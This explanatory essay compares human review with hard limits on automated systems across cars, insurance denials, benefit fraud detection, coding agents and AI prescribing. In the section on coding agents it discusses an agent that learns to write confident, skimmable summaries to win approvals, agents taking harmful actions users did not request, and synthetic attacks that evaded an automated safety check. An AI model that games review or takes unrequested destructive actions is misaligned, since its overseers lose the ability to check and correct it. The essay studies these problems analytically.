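### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

NHTSA has since investigated Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver's supervision. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), NHTSA had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In 2020 NHTSA had stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged, but here it was examining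 how the software drove, even with a driver there to correct it.

In September 2026 Tesla began running a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas. These taxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way. The day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

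Courts have started to divide responsibility between drivers and carmakers. Tesla settled with the Mountain View driver's family in April 2024, just before a trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and that the verdict would set back car safety. If awards of this size survive appeal, carmakers will bear much more of the cost when a supervising driver fails, and limiting where the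 car steers itself will look cheaper.

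## Benefits and insurance decisions: formal review and withdrawn systems

A driver supervises one car, but a doctor at an insurance company or a benefits official may have to check thousands of automated decisions a month. At that volume, careful review can cost more than the software saves. The organisation then has a reason to reduce review to a quick formality, unless the law or public pressure pushes it to restrict the software instead.

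### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of how it worked. For each claim, PxDx checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of illnesses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is not, the system marks the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's doctors, known as medical directors, signs the decision. Former employees said that the directors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

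According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time over the two months. Alan Muney, who developed the system, said that making doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

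Quick review also made it profitable to deny small claims. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after officials considering the change in 2014 estimated that it would save about $2.4 million a year. They expected Cigna to turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving roughly $135 per claim. If a doctor's review had cost more than that, the change would have lost money.

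Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna could not issue the denials without one. It does not seem to have introduced the doctor's signature to make dangerous software safer. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, instead limit what their software may do. It automatically blocks payment for claims with the wrong billing codes but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

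Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would do so after a PxDx denial. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood whether or not they were correct. Nick van Terheyden, a patient and doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer decided, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary.

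Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after patients had received care, so nobody went without treatment because of them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

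The two accounts are partly compatible, because a doctor could look at a code and a policy without opening the patient's file. But a doctor who sees only what the system has already compared can do little more than repeat the comparison. A medical director would need the patient's notes to find out that an unusual test was justified, just as child welfare staff in Allegheny County needed the original records to catch wrong scores.

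### What the court has decided

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and asked to represent others whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of it to continue. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the patients' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

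The patients said that Cigna's insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna replied that medical directors had made the decisions. The judge rejected Cigna's interpretation, holding that this wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also accepted that the alleged conduct would violate a California law under which only a qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

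The judge considered evidence on one factual question and sided with Cigna. One of the company's medical officers stated that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is mostly about how Cigna made its decisions. In principle, the patients could win an order to change the process without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

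By August 2026 only two of the six patients were still named as plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider group by 29 October 2026, with the last written arguments on it due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. On this timetable, the question of how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims will stay open until nearly five years after ProPublica's investigation.

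### California's law on medical necessity

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, restricts what software may decide and requires human review. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), prohibits an insurer's software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is not medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

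California already reserved these denials for qualified professionals, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. SB 1120 added an explicit restriction on software and a list of what the reviewer must consider. It also requires that the software use the patient's own clinical information, not rely only on group data, and remain open to state inspection. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file would struggle to comply.

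The law allows insurers to use software to recommend a denial and sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. An insurer could show the doctor a draft refusal beside a few extracts from the patient's record and expect an answer in 30 seconds. The law also does not require insurers to test whether their reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

Software can still help insurers approve care quickly. Limiting only denials makes sense because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can leave the patient with a bill or without treatment. Many insurers say they already work this way. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports a survey by state insurance regulators in which 68% of companies selling individual health insurance used AI to approve requests for treatment, or were exploring this. Only 12% were using or exploring AI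 for denials. But a company whose software picks out claims for a doctor to refuse might well answer that it does not use AI to deny them.

### Which states have followed

More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in insurance decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Their requirements differ considerably:

| What the law requires | States |
|---|---|
| Software may not refuse care as medically unnecessary | California, Texas |
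| Software may not be the only basis for refusing it | Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska, Washington |
| The reviewer must use independent judgement and not rely solely on any other source | Arizona, Utah |
| A person must be involved if software leads the insurer to pay a claim at a cheaper billing code | Illinois, Indiana |
| Software must take account of the patient's own circumstances and be open to state audit | Maryland |

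Some of these laws are not yet in force. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists start dates of 1 January 2027 for Colorado, Georgia and Utah, and 1 January 2028 for Illinois.

Texas restricts insurers the most. They may use AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. The "only basis" laws are easier to satisfy, because an insurer can point to a reviewer's signature as a second basis, as with the European rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But several of these states also specify who must review the case. Washington and California list the same three things for the reviewer to consider, and in Georgia a clinician must take part before the insurer can refuse.

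Arizona's legislators started with a bill about AI, but the final law does not focus on AI, according to the American Medical Association. It requires the medical director to review each denial individually, whatever the source of the recommendation. This avoids arguments over whether a system such as PxDx counts as an algorithm, and it also covers a nurse's recommendation that a doctor approves without reading.

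National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) notes that Washington also requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorisation denials (refusals to approve treatment in advance) made with the help of AI. If they had to report how often reviewers rejected the AI's recommendation as well, regulators could look for insurers whose doctors almost never disagree with it. Regulators would still need to check a sample of cases to tell whether the reviews were careless or the software was good.

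State laws do not cover everyone. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, follows federal rules that have required individual assessment and review by a health professional since 2024. State laws may also face a federal challenge. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes an order by President Trump that criticises "excessive State regulation" of AI.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

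Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud without requiring an official to approve each accusation. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' statements with employers' wage reports to find signs that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

People who sued over the system said that it made false accusations partly because of a practice called income spreading. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and MiDAS divided them evenly between the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer correctly reports $6,500. MiDAS spreads this over 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar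 mistake by spreading a year's income over fortnights.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), as summarised by a federal appeals court, said that people had ten days to reply and that the software treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. They said many people never saw the questions because the agency posted them to online accounts they no longer used, sometimes years after they had stopped claiming.

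The agency could demand repayment of the benefits, a fine of four times that amount, and interest. Someone who had received $3,000 in benefits could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of those accused filed for bankruptcy.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*:

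| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong | Approximate number of people or cases wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, so human involvement may have prevented thousands of false accusations. The effect may have been smaller, though, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Staff may have dealt more often with people who had answered the questionnaire, whose cases were easier to judge correctly. Charette's figures also do not show how much the staff did in each case. Even on the most favourable reading, staff helped to wrongly accuse nearly 10,000 people.

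Limits could have prevented many of these errors without any review. The agency could have barred the software from treating a quarterly average as proof of income in a particular week, or a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The agency could still have investigated real fraud, for example by asking the employer which weeks the person worked.

The agency stopped letting the software find fraud on its own in 2015, after people it had accused brought a federal lawsuit. It kept MiDAS for other work and had officials decide the fraud cases. This change both restricted the software and added human supervision, much as California's rule for insurers does. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate case, by which time some of the accused had waited more than seven years.

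### What advocates want from review

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) set out what advocates for benefit claimants would require of an agency. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. Their first recommendation is to ask whether an algorithm suits the task and to avoid using it if it does not, which they argue is the most effective way to reduce harm.

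If an agency does use such a system, they want people involved in individual decisions and in the system as a whole. The people in charge should have the power to change, suspend or stop using the system. An official in Michigan who could only overturn one accusation at a time would have had to deal with the averaging error thousands of times, but one with this wider power could have stopped the software from making it.

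They also ask agencies to design jobs that give reviewers enough time to analyse decisions and enough support to overturn them. This would remove much of the saving that attracts agencies to automation. Spending ten minutes on each of a million decisions a year would take about 167,000 hours, roughly the work of 100 full-time staff. An agency could review only the decisions that reduce or refuse a benefit, but if it plans its budget around the software's speed, it may not have enough staff even for those.

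Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that current claimants should have a say in whether the agency adopts a system and how it works. Their input could expose faults that officials miss. For example, people who had claimed unemployment benefits in Michigan could have warned the agency that they stopped checking their online accounts once they found work.

In their report, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are less certain about how to make review effective. They acknowledge that research does not show which kinds of oversight work best in benefits offices or what training reviewers need, and they tell agencies to monitor their own results. They still state that human oversight improves outcomes, citing an article by Green that mostly argues the opposite. Their case for the power to suspend a system is stronger, because suspension does not depend on a reviewer spotting each error.

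### When organisations withdraw a system

Two studies have looked at why organisations give up automated systems. *Automating Public Services*, by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues (2022), covers 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. It draws on documents, news reports and interviews. The systems included tools for detecting benefit fraud, assessing risks to children and predicting crime.

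Agencies usually cancelled systems for more than one reason. They found that the systems performed poorly or were not worth the cost, journalists exposed harm, campaigners protested, and people sued. These causes can reinforce one another. For example, a lawsuit can force an agency to release its error rates, which journalists can then report and which make it harder for managers to argue that the system saves money.

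In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Nari Johnson, Sanika Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases, some from private companies, in which organisations had abandoned a system because of actual or potential harm. They analysed accounts of each case for common themes and identified six phases, which can repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Somebody notices the harm, works out how the algorithm contributes to it, publicises it and presses the organisation to respond. The organisation then decides to stop using the system and shuts it down.

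Many systems never get past the first phase. People wrongly refused by software may not know that software was involved, or that thousands of others received the same letter. One of the patients in the Cigna case said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, although an earlier denial letter had mentioned it. Organisations that have to disclose their use of AI and publish denial rates are easier to challenge, so the new rules in Utah and Washington could lead to more withdrawals even if they do not improve individual reviews.

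Both studies include only systems that ended, so they cannot show how likely a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation is to end one. Suppose journalists had exposed half of the 61 cancelled systems. They might also have exposed 300 others that agencies kept, perhaps with an extra reviewer. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would need to start with all the systems that journalists or courts had criticised and record what happened to each.

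In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system. One was meant to help job centre staff advise people looking for work, and another to speed up disability payments. Officials had found such systems difficult to make reliable, test thoroughly and extend to large numbers of people.

The department withdrew the prototypes mostly for practical reasons, not in response to a scandal like Michigan's. Withdrawal was also relatively easy because the department's daily work did not yet depend on them. Once an agency has cut staff and promised savings, it has to replace the software's work before switching it off, and adding a reviewer may look cheaper.

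## AI chatbots, agents and prescribing systems

A company that sells an AI product to the public can ask its customers to check the output instead of paying someone to do it. Chatbot companies rely on this for most answers, but they block some kinds of output regardless of what the customer wants. Some governments have also set limits, including in healthcare.

### Notices and terms of use

Companies that run commercial chatbots tell users that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes users supervise the system while they are trying to get something done with it. They add that companies provide almost none of the tools needed to supervise it well.

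How well a user can check an answer depends on the question. A programmer can run code a chatbot wrote and see whether it works. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together probably doesn't know, and can check the answer only by looking it up elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues expect organisations to train supervisors for the job, and by that standard a notice barely counts as supervision.

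The October 2025 usage policies of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. OpenAI replied that the rule was not new and that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

Users can therefore ignore the rule, just as drivers could ignore the instruction in Tesla's manual about where to use Autopilot. The rule may also protect OpenAI, which could argue that a user harmed by wrong medical advice should have involved a doctor.

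### Agents that ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. It can delete data or publish private information before the user sees a final result, so many agents ask the user to approve actions along the way.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

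The 97% does not prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But many users had chosen to supervise less. By June 2026 almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and these rules were often broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

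Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at this kind of supervision the longer they do it. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. In research they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people who leave the work to an agent may also lose their skills.

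They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users would review its work even less carefully.

The paper reviews earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence on lost skills comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, which is different from supervising an agent for months. Its remedies suit employers better than individuals. An employer can rotate reviewers, plant errors to see who catches them, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output. Someone using an agent alone has a reason to approve the output because they want the task finished.

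### From approval to automatic blocking

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In this "auto mode", a second system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

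Before the change, Anthropic tested both arrangements on the same dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.)

| Who or what checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
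| Both, if either could stop it | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have made little difference. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check to detect. The check might miss an ordinary-looking command that a developer knows would delete the only copy of a file.

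Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

The automated check is less dependable than a dose ceiling, because it judges each action and can be wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it. Users can also switch to another mode. A sandbox is a stricter limit, which isolates the agent's tools so they cannot do damage elsewhere. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

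Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stop asking for approval. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Business customers in auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A hospital or bank usually loses some useful output when it adds a limit, but Anthropic's automated check made its product more useful because it replaced supervision that kept interrupting users.

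Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This could work better than routine approval if users give these changes as much attention as they give plans, but the experiment did not test that.

### Help with mass-casualty weapons

Developers train their chatbots to refuse to help with biological or chemical weapons, and add filters, known as misuse classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. They do not leave it to users to decide whether the chatbot should help. A user who asks for medical advice has a reason to catch mistakes in it, but a user who is planning an attack wants the dangerous answer, and the people the attack would kill take no part in the conversation.

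A company could employ its own reviewers instead. Suppose a chatbot received a billion messages a day and software sent one in every 10,000 to a specialist. At five minutes each, those 100,000 messages would occupy more than 1,000 specialists for eight hours a day. The specialists would also struggle to tell from a few messages whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. If they reviewed conversations afterwards, the company could close an attacker's account but could not take back instructions the chatbot had already given.

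Filters make mistakes too, but they can check every message before the answer reaches the user. They are hardest to design where legitimate and dangerous uses overlap. For example, the same knowledge can help a scientist develop a treatment or an attacker spread a disease, and a security team may need to test its own network with criminals' methods.

A developer whose filters are not good enough can withhold the whole product. Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,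 2026). The FAA also withheld a whole product when it grounded the 737 MAX, but only after two crashes.

Anthropic also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. No specific incident prompted this delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors do not seem to have expected its caution to cost much.

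Anthropic has also added supervision by people other than its users. It has given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, and limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. These people have time and expertise that an ordinary user lacks, and some of them can improve the filters.

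### Illinois's therapy law

In August 2025, Illinois restricted AI therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which combines limits on AI with human supervision. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They may let AI draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. Companies and professionals can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

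This division makes sense because a therapist can read a plan before using it, whereas a chatbot's reply reaches the client immediately. A client in crisis may struggle to judge whether the reply is harmful. But the Act's boundary is hard to draw, since people also discuss their distress with general chatbots that aren't sold as therapy.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has taken a more permissive approach, allowing companies to test AI prescribing within narrow limits. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their face, and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Anyone who needs another kind of medicine goes to one of the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

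Because the AI may prescribe only topical treatments, it cannot prescribe isotretinoin capsules, for which Strom favoured a hard stop in pregnancy. This protects pregnant patients even if a doctor does not notice that they are pregnant.

Doctors' supervision then loosens in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription; up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them; and after that, a physician checks a weekly sample. (Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients.) After the first stage, a doctor can no longer stop a bad prescription before it goes out, but patients have weekly check-ins, and those who are not improving can see a clinician.

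The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without an error, the upper bound would be about 0.6%. These figures assume that doctors notice every error, which studies of human supervision give little reason to expect. Nolla could check whether doctors notice errors by planting some, as airports do. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot.

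The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal. It also prohibits the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla is therefore less able than many software suppliers to leave the cost of errors to clinicians or patients, and has more reason to find those errors.

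Earlier in 2026, Utah let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and doctors then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter about how late it had learned of the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Officials included members of the board in planning the acne pilot.

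### What separates the cases

Four differences may help explain why companies and governments supervise some outputs and block others:

| Output | Who could be harmed | Qualified reviewer when the output appears | How easy it is to define what to block | Share of the product's value | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot answers | Mostly the user | Sometimes the user | Hard | Most of it | Notices and terms |
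| A coding agent's actions | The user, employer or others | Often the user, but tired or distracted | Easy for some commands | Most of it | Approval, then automatic blocking |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Large numbers of other people | None | Easy in clear cases, hard where research overlaps | Very little | Refusals and filters |
| AI therapy in Illinois | The client | None if the client is alone with a chatbot | Hard at the edges | Nearly all of it for a therapy chatbot | Ban, with review of treatment plans |
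| Acne prescriptions in Utah | The patient | A doctor, at first | Easy, using a list of drugs | Little, since many patients need only topical treatment | A limit, with supervision that loosens |

Developers give up little by refusing to help with mass-casualty weapons, while refusing every medical question would deprive many users of something they want. Commercial value is therefore a plausible part of why developers treat the two differently. But help with weapons also endangers far more people and has no suitable reviewer, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most.

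The coding agent is more informative because Anthropic changed its safeguard while the product stayed much the same. Many users were qualified to review the agent's actions, but Anthropic found that people in its experiment missed most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic could also replace approval with automatic blocking without making the product less useful. If blocking had stopped most users from finishing their work, Anthropic might have kept asking for approval despite the test results.

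Illinois and Utah have made different choices even within mental healthcare. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes a system from Legion Health that can renew certain psychiatric drugs but cannot diagnose patients, start treatment, change doses or switch medicines. One reason for the difference may be that permitted renewals are much easier to list than safe things to say to someone in distress. Politics may matter too, because Utah created a programme to relax rules for AI companies while it studies the results.
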